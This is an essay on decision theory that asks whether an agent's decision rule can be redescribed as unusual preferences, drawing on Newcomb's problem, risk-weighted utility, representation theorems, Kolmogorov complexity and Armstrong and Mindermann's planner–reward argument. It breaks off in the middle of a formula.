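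*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preference ordering. Two functions that lead to the same policy may therefore still mean different things, since they can rank the other policies differently.

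### A desire that defeats itself

The failures so far come from restricting too tightly what the utility function may depend on. Wolfgang Schwarz describes the opposite problem in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*. If people may value anything, someone could value not maximising expected utility.

Suppose a person's only basic desire is to choose an option that doesn't maximise expected utility, and they know this for certain. If one option had higher expected utility than the rest, choosing it would frustrate the desire and choosing any other would satisfy it, so the other options would have higher expected utility, which is a contradiction. Schwarz thinks every option must therefore have the same expected utility, though he says the argument isn't trivial. But then every choice maximises expected utility, so the person can never get what they want.

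It gets worse if the person also likes apples, though less than they like not maximising. They have to choose between an apple and a banana:

- If only the apple maximises expected utility, it has one attraction and one larger drawback. The banana has neither, so the banana is better.
- If only the banana maximises, the apple has two attractions and the banana has none, so the apple is better.
- If both maximise, they share the drawback and the apple is still an apple, so the apple is better.

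Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility. The indicator function can still match whichever fruit the person eats, but it describes someone who wants an apple, say, and leaves out the desire that made the case interesting. A recasting can therefore match all of a person's behaviour and still be unable to include what they say they want.

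### How finely to divide outcomes

If adding detail to the outcomes can excuse the traveller and the lottery-player, it could seemingly excuse anyone. The philosopher John Broome raised this worry with the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

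Maurice can escape the cycle by treating staying at home as two different outcomes. Staying at home is merely restful when the alternative was Rome, but cowardly when the alternative was the mountains. With four outcomes instead of three, he can rank them in order. But anyone with cyclic preferences can do the same by counting each option as a new outcome whenever the alternative changes. If this were always allowed, transitivity and independence would not rule out any preferences.

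Broome allows a distinction between two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is reasonable to mind cowardice, Maurice is not irrational. The same test applies to the TDT agent with a $980,000 taste for holding both boxes. Unless it is reasonable to want a second box regardless of what is in it, "a million dollars in one box" and "a million dollars in two boxes" are the same outcome, and the two-boxer cannot be recast in this way.

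This approach requires someone to say which preferences are reasonable. Followers of David Hume deny that reason can criticise what people ultimately want, and many of them like decision theory because it seemed to demand only consistency. Broome argued that they can't keep both this view and decision theory. In the 1990s, Philip Pettit and James Dreier replied on the Humeans' behalf that the agent's own concerns can settle which preferences are reasonable. On Pettit's account, people want things because of the properties they take those things to have, so Maurice may distinguish two ways of staying at home if he himself cares about cowardice.

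Under that limit, a man with Maurice's cyclic preferences who doesn't care about cowardice, or anything else that changes with the alternatives, is still inconsistent. But the limit excludes less than Broome's rule does, because it would allow an agent that really had the date-dependent taste for $1,000 that Nesov imagined. It also requires evidence, beyond the choices in dispute, of what the agent cares about. Otherwise one could invent a concern to fit each choice.

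José Luis Bermúdez thinks that no account of what the utility function may depend on will let decision theory do everything people want from it. Buchak (2009) sets out his argument in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. People use the theory to guide their own choices, to judge whether choices are rational, and to explain and predict what others do. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies, most prefer the gamble. Predicting these choices requires treating 200 people saved and 400 dead as different outcomes, but anyone judging whether the choices are rational will want to treat them as the same.

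Bermúdez argues that Broome's rule doesn't solve the problem, because it can't be the basis for judging preferences. To know whether two outcomes are distinct, one must already know whether it is rational to prefer one to the other, which is what the theory was supposed to help determine. The objection seems right as far as it goes. The rule relies on a judgement made elsewhere, so it can't help people who disagree about whether the two-boxer's taste for boxes is rational.

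Bermúdez then claims that the theory can't serve any of its uses, because they depend on one another. For example, he thinks a theory can only have authority over people's choices if they can use it to deliberate. Buchak finds most of the book convincing but doubts this step. Bermúdez himself judges how people set up a decision problem, and on his account they can't use decision theory to deliberate about that. If Buchak is right, one could use different outcomes for different purposes. The taxi ride may belong in a prediction of what the traveller will do, even if it doesn't excuse the traveller.

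### Risk in the rule or in the outcomes

Buchak accounts for the Allais choices by changing the decision rule rather than redescribing the outcomes. In her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people may rationally differ in their attitude to risk as well as in their utilities and beliefs. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive increase in utility, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that aren't certain count for less than they do in expected utility.

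Suppose the outcomes in the Allais lotteries have utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $100 million and 2 for $500 million. Lottery B has a 99% chance of at least $100 million and a 10% chance of the further step to $500 million. With the squared function, its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
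| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 | 0.0999 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 | 0.0979 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

An expected utility maximiser with these utilities chooses B and D. The risk-weighted agent chooses A and D, as many people do, and this choice doesn't depend on disappointment.

Richard Pettigrew answered that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, if outcomes may include facts about the gamble that produced them. The last column of the table shows one way to do this, which is to subtract 0.0999 from the utility of every outcome reached through lottery B, 0.18 from every outcome reached through D, and so on. The expected utilities then equal the risk-weighted ones, and the agent becomes an orthodox maximiser who dislikes risky gambles.

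Buchak rejects this description of the people she has in mind. In her view, an attitude to risk is about how to pursue one's ends when success is uncertain, so someone who wants only money can still be cautious. The charges in the table give her some support, because calculating them requires applying the squared function to the whole lottery. The new utility function therefore contains a copy of her decision rule, just as the TDT agent's bonus contained a copy of CDT. But Pettigrew can reply that people do dislike risk for its own sake, and the choices alone won't settle which of them is right.

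### Duties recast as goals

Moral philosophers have a version of this argument. *Consequentialists* hold that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Most other theories include duties that hold even when breaking them would have better results, such as a duty not to kill one person to save five. To *consequentialize* such a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. The usual method is to count whatever the duty concerns as part of the outcome, so that "five people die and I kill nobody" ranks above "five people live and I have killed someone".

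This gets harder when outcomes are uncertain. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) examines absolutists who think that no amount of ordinary benefit can justify breaking a duty, but who accept tiny risks of breaking one. If killing has a finite disvalue, a large enough benefit outweighs it. If the disvalue is infinite, any act with some chance of killing someone has an expected value of minus infinity, so driving to work is as bad as murder. One could instead rank acts by their risk of killing and use ordinary benefits only to break ties, but an absolutist would then have to sit still if moving raised the risk at all.

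Some philosophers ignore any possibility whose probability is below a threshold. Barrington shows that the verdict then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.3%, and two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he can't ignore the risk and must not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

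His own proposal is *filtered maximization*, in which the agent discards every act that does too badly by the standard of duty, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. This filter can conflict with independence. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk of killing. Plan A brings a benefit of 1 at no risk, and plan B brings a benefit of 3 at a 2% risk, so the agent chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or nothing happens. B's risk falls to 1%, which the filter allows, and its expected benefit is 1.5 against 0.5 for A, so the agent switches to B. Bowling and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in reinforcement learning tasks where the agent maximises one expected reward subject to a constraint on another.

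A consequentializer can still put "I took an unacceptable risk" into the outcome and give it a low enough value. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem, considered a similar move, giving one's own violations of rights infinite negative weight among one's goals. He called this way of turning constraints into goals gimmicky. The complaint is that the ranking explains nothing, because one has to consult the duties to rank the outcomes and then only derives the same duties from the ranking.

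Campbell Brown objected in 2011 that some theories don't fit consequentialism even with gimmicks. He defined consequentialism as the view that a single ranking of outcomes holds for everyone, and that acts are right when they lead to the highest-ranked outcome available. He proved that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions, which he called agent-neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

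Egoism violates agent-neutrality. If Alice and Bob could each bring about either of the same two worlds, egoism may require Alice to choose one and Bob the other, and no shared ranking can put each world above the other. Many consequentializers, including Dreier, avoid this by allowing each person a separate ranking, so here the proof depends on a definition they reject. Dominance concerns whether verdicts about the same outcomes are consistent across choices. A theory whose verdicts form a cycle, like the traveller's preferences, fits no ranking unless we divide the outcomes more finely.

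Neither adding detail to the outcomes nor giving each agent a private ranking works for moral dilemmas. Suppose a woman has made two promises and can keep only one, and some theory holds that breaking either is wrong. Any ranking of her options puts at least one at the top, and consequentialism counts that one as right. An observer could still recast her behaviour, whichever promise she breaks, but no ranking can reproduce the verdict that both choices are wrong.

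## Whether the line between decision rule and preference is arbitrary

After a successful recasting, two descriptions fit everything the agent does. Nesov called the line between algorithm and preference arbitrary because he saw it as a case of "code vs. data", as he wrote in his comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A program's code is its instructions, and its data is what those instructions work on. In this comparison, an agent's decision rule is its code and its utility function is a table that the code reads.

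When a CDT machine rewrites itself, one could describe the new machine as having either distorted preferences or a decision rule with special cases dating from when it gave up CDT. Nesov thought these descriptions were roughly equivalent.

### One program written twice

The short Python program below chooses like Nesov's agent, whose preference for the $1,000 ends in October 2060. The numbers are the expected dollars from each choice with a 99% predictor, and the last line picks the option with the largest number.

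```
value = {"one box": 990000, "both boxes": 11000}

def choose(period):
    if period == "early":
        return "both boxes"
    return max(value, key=value.get)
```

The next program has no exception in its instructions. The table has an extra row instead.

```
value = {
    "early": {"one box": 0, "both boxes": 1},
    "late":  {"one box": 990000, "both boxes": 11000},
}

def choose(period):
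    row = value[period]
    return max(row, key=row.get)
```

Both programs take two boxes until 2060 and one box after that. Someone reading the first program would probably say the agent wants money and has a bug, while someone reading the second would say the agent always picks what it values most and until 2060 happens to value having two boxes.

A programmer could go further in either direction. They could delete the table and write a separate "if" line for every case, so that the agent is all procedure. Or they could treat the whole first program, including the exception, as data. This is what happens when the program runs, because the Python interpreter is itself a program that takes the first program's text as input.

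So Nesov was right about programs if all that matters is which inputs lead to which outputs. He still found the division useful. In another comment that is probably his, he compared an AI to engineering software that contains the laws of mechanics and needs a building plan from its user. Given a random plan, the software may do very well at solving a hard problem other than the one the user needed solved.

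### Trading beliefs against desires

Philosophers have long argued about the similar question of whether an agent's choices determine what it believes. Suppose a woman is choosing between a picnic and a museum, and thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. A dry picnic has a utility of 2 for her, a wet picnic −1, and the museum −0.5 in any weather. The picnic's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, against −0.5 for the museum, so she chooses the picnic.

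Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), pointed out that her beliefs could have a very different description. Replace each probability p with

b = 9p + 1

so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. Rain and no rain now get 5.5 each. These numbers break the laws of probability, because they add up to 11 while "rain or no rain" gets only 10. Putting them into the ordinary formula would also cause trouble: the museum would be worth −5.5 if she listed the two kinds of weather separately and −5 if she didn't. But the decision rule can change to match. Instead of adding up p × u for each event, add up b × u − u:

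- picnic: (5.5 × 2 − 2) + (5.5 × (−1) + 1) = 4.5
- museum: (5.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5) + (5.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5) = −4.5

Each total is nine times the original because b × u − u always equals 9pu, so every preference stays the same. Zynda concluded that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them.

Another way of redescribing her leaves the decision rule alone. It belongs to a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed with help from the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which agents assign probabilities to their own acts as well as to the weather. The utility of an act, or of anything else that might be true, is the average utility of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey and Bolker showed that the following changes preserve every preference:

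P′ = P(cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

The letters a, b, c and d stand for fixed numbers (this b is unrelated to Zynda's). ad must be greater than bc, cU + d must be positive for every possibility, and cU + d must equal 1 when U is the agent's average utility over all the possibilities. Suppose the woman gives a probability of one half to going to the museum and a quarter to each kind of picnic. Her average utility is then 0, and a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1 meet the conditions.

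| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry picnic | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Wet picnic | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Museum | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/8 | −2/3 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1. The picnic as a whole has a new utility of (½ × 1 + ⅛ × (−2)) ÷ ⅝ = 0.4, and the museum has −0.67, so she still prefers the picnic. This works in general because U′ rises when U rises, and because P′ × U′ = P(aU + b), so an option's new utility is still the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' new utilities.

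Under the first description, she thinks a picnic has a 50% chance of rain, and a wet picnic is only slightly worse for her than the museum. Under the second, she thinks the chance is 20% and minds getting wet much more. This seems more troubling than Zynda's example, because both describe an ordinary person. But if things could get arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad for her, only one set of probabilities would fit, because any c other than 0 would make some probability negative.

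### When a second description is just a change of units

The choice between measuring a table in metres and in feet is arbitrary because a table with a given length in metres must also have the equivalent length in feet. The same reasoning applies to describing an agent as having a bad decision theory or strange goals only if the agent's choices are the only facts that could make either description right or wrong.

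Some decision theorists think that preferences come first and that probabilities are just a convenient way to summarise them. Edward Elliott calls these theorists constructivists in the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. He is a realist, who thinks that degrees of belief exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. But he still regards Zynda's example as a mere change of notation.

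Elliott compares this to measuring length. On the ordinary scale, we add the lengths of two rods to get their total length when laid end to end. If we instead recorded ten to the power of each length, we would multiply the numbers. Hooke's law, by which the force on a spring is proportional to how far it has stretched, would need a new formula, but springs would behave as before. In the same way, he thinks, the 5.5 with the altered decision rule describes the same woman as the 50% with the ordinary rule.

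The philosopher Alan Hájek answered Zynda that b is not a probability function under the standard axioms. Elliott replies that this would matter only if degrees of belief could have just one correct numerical description. He suspects that degrees of belief are patterns of connections between neurons, which don't obey or break the laws of arithmetic.

But Elliott doesn't accept every redescription that preserves preferences. Suppose we redescribe the woman as thinking the chance of rain is 10% and caring nine times as much about everything when it rains. This description multiplies her original utilities by 5 for rain and by 5/9 for dry weather. The picnic still comes to 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × (10/9) = 0.5 and the museum to −0.5, but Elliott counts this as a different psychology.

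His test is whether one can translate the beliefs and the desires separately, each by a fixed rule, so that any beliefs can still go with any desires. Zynda's example passes because b depends only on p and the utilities don't change. The 10% description fails because the museum's utility changes from −0.5 in all weather to −2.5 in the rain and about −0.28 in the dry, so no fixed rule turns the old utilities into the new ones.

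Elliott doesn't discuss the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation, but it also seems to fail. The dry picnic and the wet picnic both began with a probability of one quarter, and the transformation changed these to one half and one eighth, respectively. So one has to know how much she would like the result before translating either probability.

Recasting a CDT agent as a TDT agent fails for a related reason. The bonus it needs, (2a − 1)M, depends on the predictor's accuracy a and the large prize M. The agent can only act on its beliefs about these, so one has to consult those beliefs to find its new tastes. If Elliott's test is the right one, then the two descriptions of the agent in the 2009 argument can't both be true, though the test doesn't show which one is, if either. The test also won't persuade a constructivist, who doesn't accept that anything underlies the preferences.

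Zynda suggested a compromise in which perhaps only what all the rival descriptions share is real, and he thought this might be no more than the order in which the agent ranks events by likelihood. But if the 10% description is allowed, the descriptions don't share even that order, since the woman originally thought rain and dry weather equally likely. Elliott also objects that the two scales of length don't share addition, yet nobody concludes that adding lengths in metres is meaningless.

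### Beliefs and desires as states of mind

A common reply to the constructivist is that beliefs and desires are mental states, not summaries of what people choose. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller who never gets tired doesn't make it a human teller.

They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who at first maximises expected utility. Then a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behaviour, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would put her there, yet he acts to keep her safe. A theorem that infers beliefs and desires from preferences still assigns him the ones he had before the blow.

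One might object that no mind could be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption about how minds work, which doesn't follow from the theorem. They think the evidence is against any very tight connection between what people believe and what they do. Beliefs affect anger and fear as well as choice, and these emotions can interfere with what people do. Someone may know that cockroaches are harmless and still leave the room to avoid brushing one off a desk.

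Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek separated belief from preference further in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences. If the monk is possible, his degrees of belief can't consist in facts about his preferences. Eriksson and Hájek proposed treating degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no definition in terms of choice.

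In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) starts from an agent's beliefs and desires, represented as probabilities and utilities, and works out which preferences it ought to have. On the orthodox view, he says, an agent with probabilities and utilities can't fail to maximise expected utility, because if its preferences don't fit the calculation, the numbers in the calculation weren't really the agent's. Easwaran begins with cases in which one act gives better results than another whatever happens, then adds cases in which the agent ought to be indifferent. If it should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it should prefer A to C. Later steps can fill gaps in the ranking but can't reverse earlier judgements, and some gaps may remain, such as between life as a soldier and life as a priest.

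On this approach, a woman who is sure it will rain and would rather be in the museum than at a wet picnic makes a mistake if she goes on the picnic anyway. The decision rule is also a separate part of the approach, and Easwaran says that someone who preferred a different rule, perhaps one more cautious about risk, could use it instead without starting again. He doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

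Some people who believe in mental states deny that utility functions describe them. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Johanna Thoma defends the behavioural reading, on which "an agent prefers A to B" means only that the agent does or would choose A over B. People choose out of habit, on impulse and after long thought, and researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice can cover all these cases if it includes no claims about what happens inside the agent.

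Thoma's main argument is that the preferences in a decision theorist's model are often too detailed to be plausible as mental states. We would ordinarily explain why she drank from a mug by saying that she wanted some coffee. But the model has to contain something more like a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. She thinks the simple desire, which we infer from the pattern of detailed preferences, explains her action better.

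If she is right, a utility function with a bonus of (2a − 1)M for holding two boxes may be a harmless way to record a two-boxer's choices, but it would be a mistake to say that the two-boxer *wants* two boxes. So one can accept the behavioural reading of decision theory and still think there is a fact about what the person wants.

Asking a two-boxer to explain their choice helps only if we treat the answer as evidence of how they reached the decision. A person who follows CDT would presumably say that the money is already in the box or it isn't, while a person who loves boxes would talk about boxes. But a complete policy includes what an agent says, so a thorough recasting of the CDT follower as an agent with strange preferences will reproduce the same words.

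Meacham and Weisberg's argument and Easwaran's theory can't be used to decide which description of a system is correct unless the system has beliefs and desires. We can safely assume that people do, though it isn't clear that their states of mind are definite enough to distinguish one decision rule from another. Nesov's petunia may not have beliefs and desires, and a bank machine seems not to.

### Changing one part at a time

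Elliott's requirement that any beliefs could go with any desires suggests an experiment: change only what the agent wants, and see what it does.

This is easy to do with the two Python programs. Suppose the boxes contain vouchers for vaccine doses, a million in the closed box and a thousand in the clear one. Someone replaces each program's table with one that values only doses, which makes one box worth 990,000 and both boxes worth 11,000 at any date. The second program now takes one box whatever the date. The first keeps taking both boxes until October 2060, because the exception was never in its table. The programs had always behaved alike before this change, but a reader of the code would already have called the first program's two-boxing a bug and the second's a preference.

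Changing an agent's goal also distinguishes CDT from a TDT agent that imitates it because it gets a bonus for holding two boxes. A CDT agent that switches from wanting dollars to wanting doses still takes both boxes, but the TDT agent takes only one if the new goal replaces the bonus as well as the money.

Changing a belief can also work. A TDT agent with a fixed bonus stops imitating CDT once it learns that the predictor is accurate enough. If the bonus instead grows with the agent's estimate of the predictor's accuracy, changing that belief also changes the desire.

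A disposition that persists whatever the agent wants, and rescales to fit each new goal, functions as a decision rule, and calling it a taste seems perverse. One could describe the CDT agent that switched to vaccines as a TDT agent that kept its taste for two boxes. Nothing in its behaviour rules this out, and one could say the same after the next change of goal. But the taste would have to survive every such change and be rescaled each time, so that a bonus once worth 980,000 dollars to the agent was now worth 980,000 doses.

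The experiment depends on changing the goal and nothing else. A programmer can do this by editing a table, because the programmer knows what the table is for. In other systems, we may need to locate the goal before we can tell whether a change affected only the goal, and where the goal is was the original question. For example, hunger makes people want food more, but it may also make them impatient and careless, which looks more like a change in how they choose.

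For some systems, no such change exists. Dai's giant lookup table contains only responses, and editing one entry changes one response. The edit could be described equally accurately as changing the agent's preference in that case or as adding an exception to its rule.

### Looking inside

One could also look for the line inside the system. If a goal is stored in one place and the procedure that uses it in another, and both help produce the behaviour, then the line between them is a fact about how the system works. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a similar view about people. He thought that believing something means having a mental representation of it that plays a certain role in thought.

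Degrees of belief are awkward for Fodor's view, because a sentence is either stored or not. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) argues that the view can account for them by also appealing to people's dispositions to form representations. That may well be right, but then we shouldn't expect to find the number 0.5 stored in someone's head beside "it will rain". Utilities could also turn out not to be stored as numbers.

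In a computer, the decision rule and the preference are easier to find, but the answer depends on which level of the system one describes. The first program's exception is part of the Python interpreter's input. If one treats the interpreter as part of the machine, the exception is an instruction and the table is data. Both descriptions are correct at their own level, so anyone who asks about "the agent" has to say which level they mean. For the box-choosing program, the natural level is the one at which something compares boxes, and at that level the exception is in the procedure. Nesov's claim that the line is arbitrary is too strong for a program like this one, if one can read the code.

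But the parts may not survive when a compiler translates the code into instructions for the processor, because many compilers also simplify the code. If a compiler knew that the tables would never change, it could reduce both Python programs to the same instruction: return "both boxes" if the date is early and "one box" otherwise. The compiled code would then have no table to replace and no comparison to find. The original files might show that one programmer had made a mistake and the other had carried out an odd request, but that is a fact about the programmers rather than the compiled code.

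People are probably somewhere in between. Thoma describes a variety of ways of choosing, which suggests that whether the line is arbitrary may differ from one choice to the next. Someone who works through Newcomb's problem on paper may have a goal and a way of reasoning that an outsider could tell apart, while someone who grabs both boxes out of habit may not. An observer who has only behaviour to go on, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, can't distinguish these two cases. Any remaining reason to prefer one description of the compiled program has to come from the descriptions themselves, for example that one is shorter.

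## What compact means, and whether simplicity picks out the right description

In 2009, Yudkowsky complained that recasting a CDT agent as a sane one makes its preferences non-compact. His complaint was partly about how long a description those preferences need. Checking this requires a way to measure the length of a description, which computer scientists usually do in bits.

Suppose an agent receives 20 signals, each either on or off, and responds with one of four acts. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of signals, and it takes two bits to name one of four acts, so a lookup table for the agent's policy takes 2,097,152 bits. But perhaps the agent just counts the signals that are on, divides by four and uses the remainder (0, 1, 2 or 3) to pick its act. Then this line of Python specifies the same policy:

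```
lambda s: sum(s) % 4
```

The line has 20 characters, which is 160 bits at eight bits each. The table is about 13,000 times as long.

Most policies have no such shortcut, so an agent whose behaviour fits in one line is very unusual. There are 2 to the power 2,097,152 possible tables, but fewer than 2 to the power 2,097,142 programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than a table, so more than 99.9% of the tables can't be shortened by that much.

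### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs x. No general procedure can calculate K, but the length of any program that outputs x is an upper limit on K(x). By this measure, a preference is compact if its K is low.

How compactly something can be described depends on the language. As *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out, if a language has a built-in command for some object, the object's complexity in that language is trivially small. Someone could pick a random table of two million bits and add a one-letter command to Python that prints it.

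The choice of language can make only a limited difference. A programmer can run any Python program in LISP by first writing a Python interpreter in LISP. The shortest LISP program for an object is therefore longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the object is. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) state this as the *invariance theorem*, which says that for any two suitable languages, an object's two complexities differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. If the constant is 100,000 bits, it hardly matters for an object of a billion bits, but it can reverse any comparison between objects of a few thousand bits.

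Small differences in length can also make large differences in probability. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) turns Occam's razor into probabilities in the usual way, by giving a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A description 10 bits longer than its rival then starts out 1,024 times less probable, and one 100 bits longer starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable.

### A decision theory inside a utility function

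How long is the utility function that makes a sane agent behave like a CDT agent? Let D be a program for CDT and U a program for the wish for money. The new utility function, U′, can contain both programs. It is the indicator function again, except that it runs D on U to find out what the CDT agent would do instead of looking the answer up in a table. If T is a program for TDT, then

K(T, U′) ≤ K(D, U) + K(T) + c

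where c is the length of the few lines that compare acts and assign the 1s and 0s. The extra length, K(T) + c, is the same however complicated the agent's goals are and however many situations it may face.

For example, suppose CDT takes 3,000 bits to write down, TDT 5,000, the wish for money 200 and the extra lines 300. The original pair then takes 3,200 bits and the recast pair 8,500. The preference grows from 200 bits to 3,500, but that is only about 440 characters of text. If the agent's original goals took ten million bits instead of 200, the two pairs would take 10,003,000 and 10,008,300 bits, a difference of about 0.05%.

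Nesov's date-dependent preference takes little information to describe too. The date 15 October 2060 is day 33,160 counting from the start of 1970, and that number fits in 16 bits.

If "non-compact" means having high Kolmogorov complexity, Yudkowsky was wrong to apply it to the recast preferences of a CDT agent. A preference for whatever a short decision theory recommends in each situation has a short description, because the description can refer to the theory.

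With weights of 2⁻ⁿ, 5,300 extra bits would still be a decisive reason to prefer the original description of the small agent, as he could reply, but most of the difference would disappear in a language that had TDT as a built-in command. The recasting doesn't need TDT, since any rule that picks the highest-scoring act will do, and such a rule takes about a line of code. The remaining extra length comes from the wrapping. It favours the original description, but it would equally favour describing a TDT agent as a TDT agent instead of as a CDT agent with odd tastes, so it doesn't show which decision theory is better.

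### Other things "non-compact" could mean

Perhaps Yudkowsky had in mind a language that has words for outcomes, such as sums of money, but none for decision procedures or for how an agent reached an outcome. "More money is better" is short in that language, but the two-boxer's tastes can't be described in it, just as no utility function over money could describe Ann's habit of pressing red buttons. If we add words for boxes and predictors but still none for procedures, each kind of problem needs its own clause, like the bonus of (2a − 1)M for Newcomb's problem. The description then grows with the number of problems, which fits Yudkowsky's picture well. But it grows only because the language can't describe how outcomes came about, and such a language can't express some ordinary wishes either. For example, a chess player may want to win without help from a computer, which few people would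 call a complicated preference.

The complaint could instead be about explanation. The LessWrong critic of the indicator function objected that the new agent only picks what the old one has already chosen. In the version with the bonus, the bonus cancels TDT's calculation. Either way, the description gives the agent a good decision theory that makes no difference to what it does. That seems a real defect, and it is probably close to what Yudkowsky meant when he asked what anyone would accomplish by talking this way. But it isn't a matter of length, since a part of the description that makes no difference could still be very short.

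The recast preferences may also transfer badly to new situations. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a practical reason to care about this in a paper that helped start inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their argument that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. Suppose a robot crosses a grid of 100 squares to reach one corner. A table listing its move from each square takes 200 bits, while naming the corner takes 7. If someone builds a wall across the grid, a planner that knows the goal can work out a new route, but a robot following the table will run into the wall.

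A utility function copied from the table has the same weakness, but U′ doesn't, because it can be applied to a new problem by working out what a CDT agent would do. U′ causes trouble when it is given to an agent with a better decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent that only wants money takes one box, but a TDT agent with U′ still takes two. Whether U′ transfers well therefore depends on whether the aim is to predict the old agent or to get more of what it wanted.

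### Planners and rewards

Human goals and mistakes are much more complicated than those of an agent in front of two boxes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer who preferred simple explanations could separate a person's goals from their mistakes. They model a person as a *planner* and a *reward function*. The reward function R gives each act in each state of the world a number from −1 to 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's intelligence and biases. A planner–reward pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

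They also give the observer a large advantage by assuming it already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Any remaining uncertainty is therefore not due to a lack of data.

Most methods for inferring rewards assume a particular planner. They model people as choosing the best act, or as choosing with some random error, so that better acts are more probable. But people's errors aren't random, so under such a method someone who makes the same mistake every day will appear to want the result.

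The LessWrong post *humans have no values* gives an example of what happens without an assumption about the planner. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. Perhaps it likes the first button, and the switch makes it malfunction. Perhaps it likes the second button and malfunctions whenever it presses the first. Or it may like whichever button the switch selects and never malfunction.

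Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem covers every such case. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, because p can ignore the reward function and always return π. A man who loses every game of chess may want to win and play terribly, or want to lose and be good at it, or want world peace and have a planner that maps that goal to losing at chess. The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

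An AI that has to act on such evidence can go badly wrong. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. For any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and −R is the same function with every sign reversed. The worst policy under R is the best under −R, so a policy's regrets under the two functions add up to the full gap, and at least one of them must be half the gap or more. If two acts are worth 1 and −1, for example, the gap is 2, and tossing a coin between them gives an average reward of 0 and an average regret of 1, whichever act is the good one.

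A referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the paper's regret bound in 2017 for AIs that receive a corrupted reward signal. The referee advised putting more emphasis on the paper's argument about simplicity.

### Three pairs that are always short

One normally escapes theorems like these by assuming that simple hypotheses are more probable. A planner that turns a wish for world peace into lost chess games sounds like a poor hypothesis, and one might expect it to have a long description. To show that this doesn't help, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

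| Planner | Reward function | Implied picture of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: picks the act with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for the act that π picks, 0 for the rest | Wants to do exactly what they do and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Hates everything they do and always picks the worst act |

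R_π is the indicator function in another form. Now let (p, R) be any other pair that fits π, including the one that people would recognise as a fair account of the person's goals and failings. Then:

K(greedy planner, R_π) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + c′

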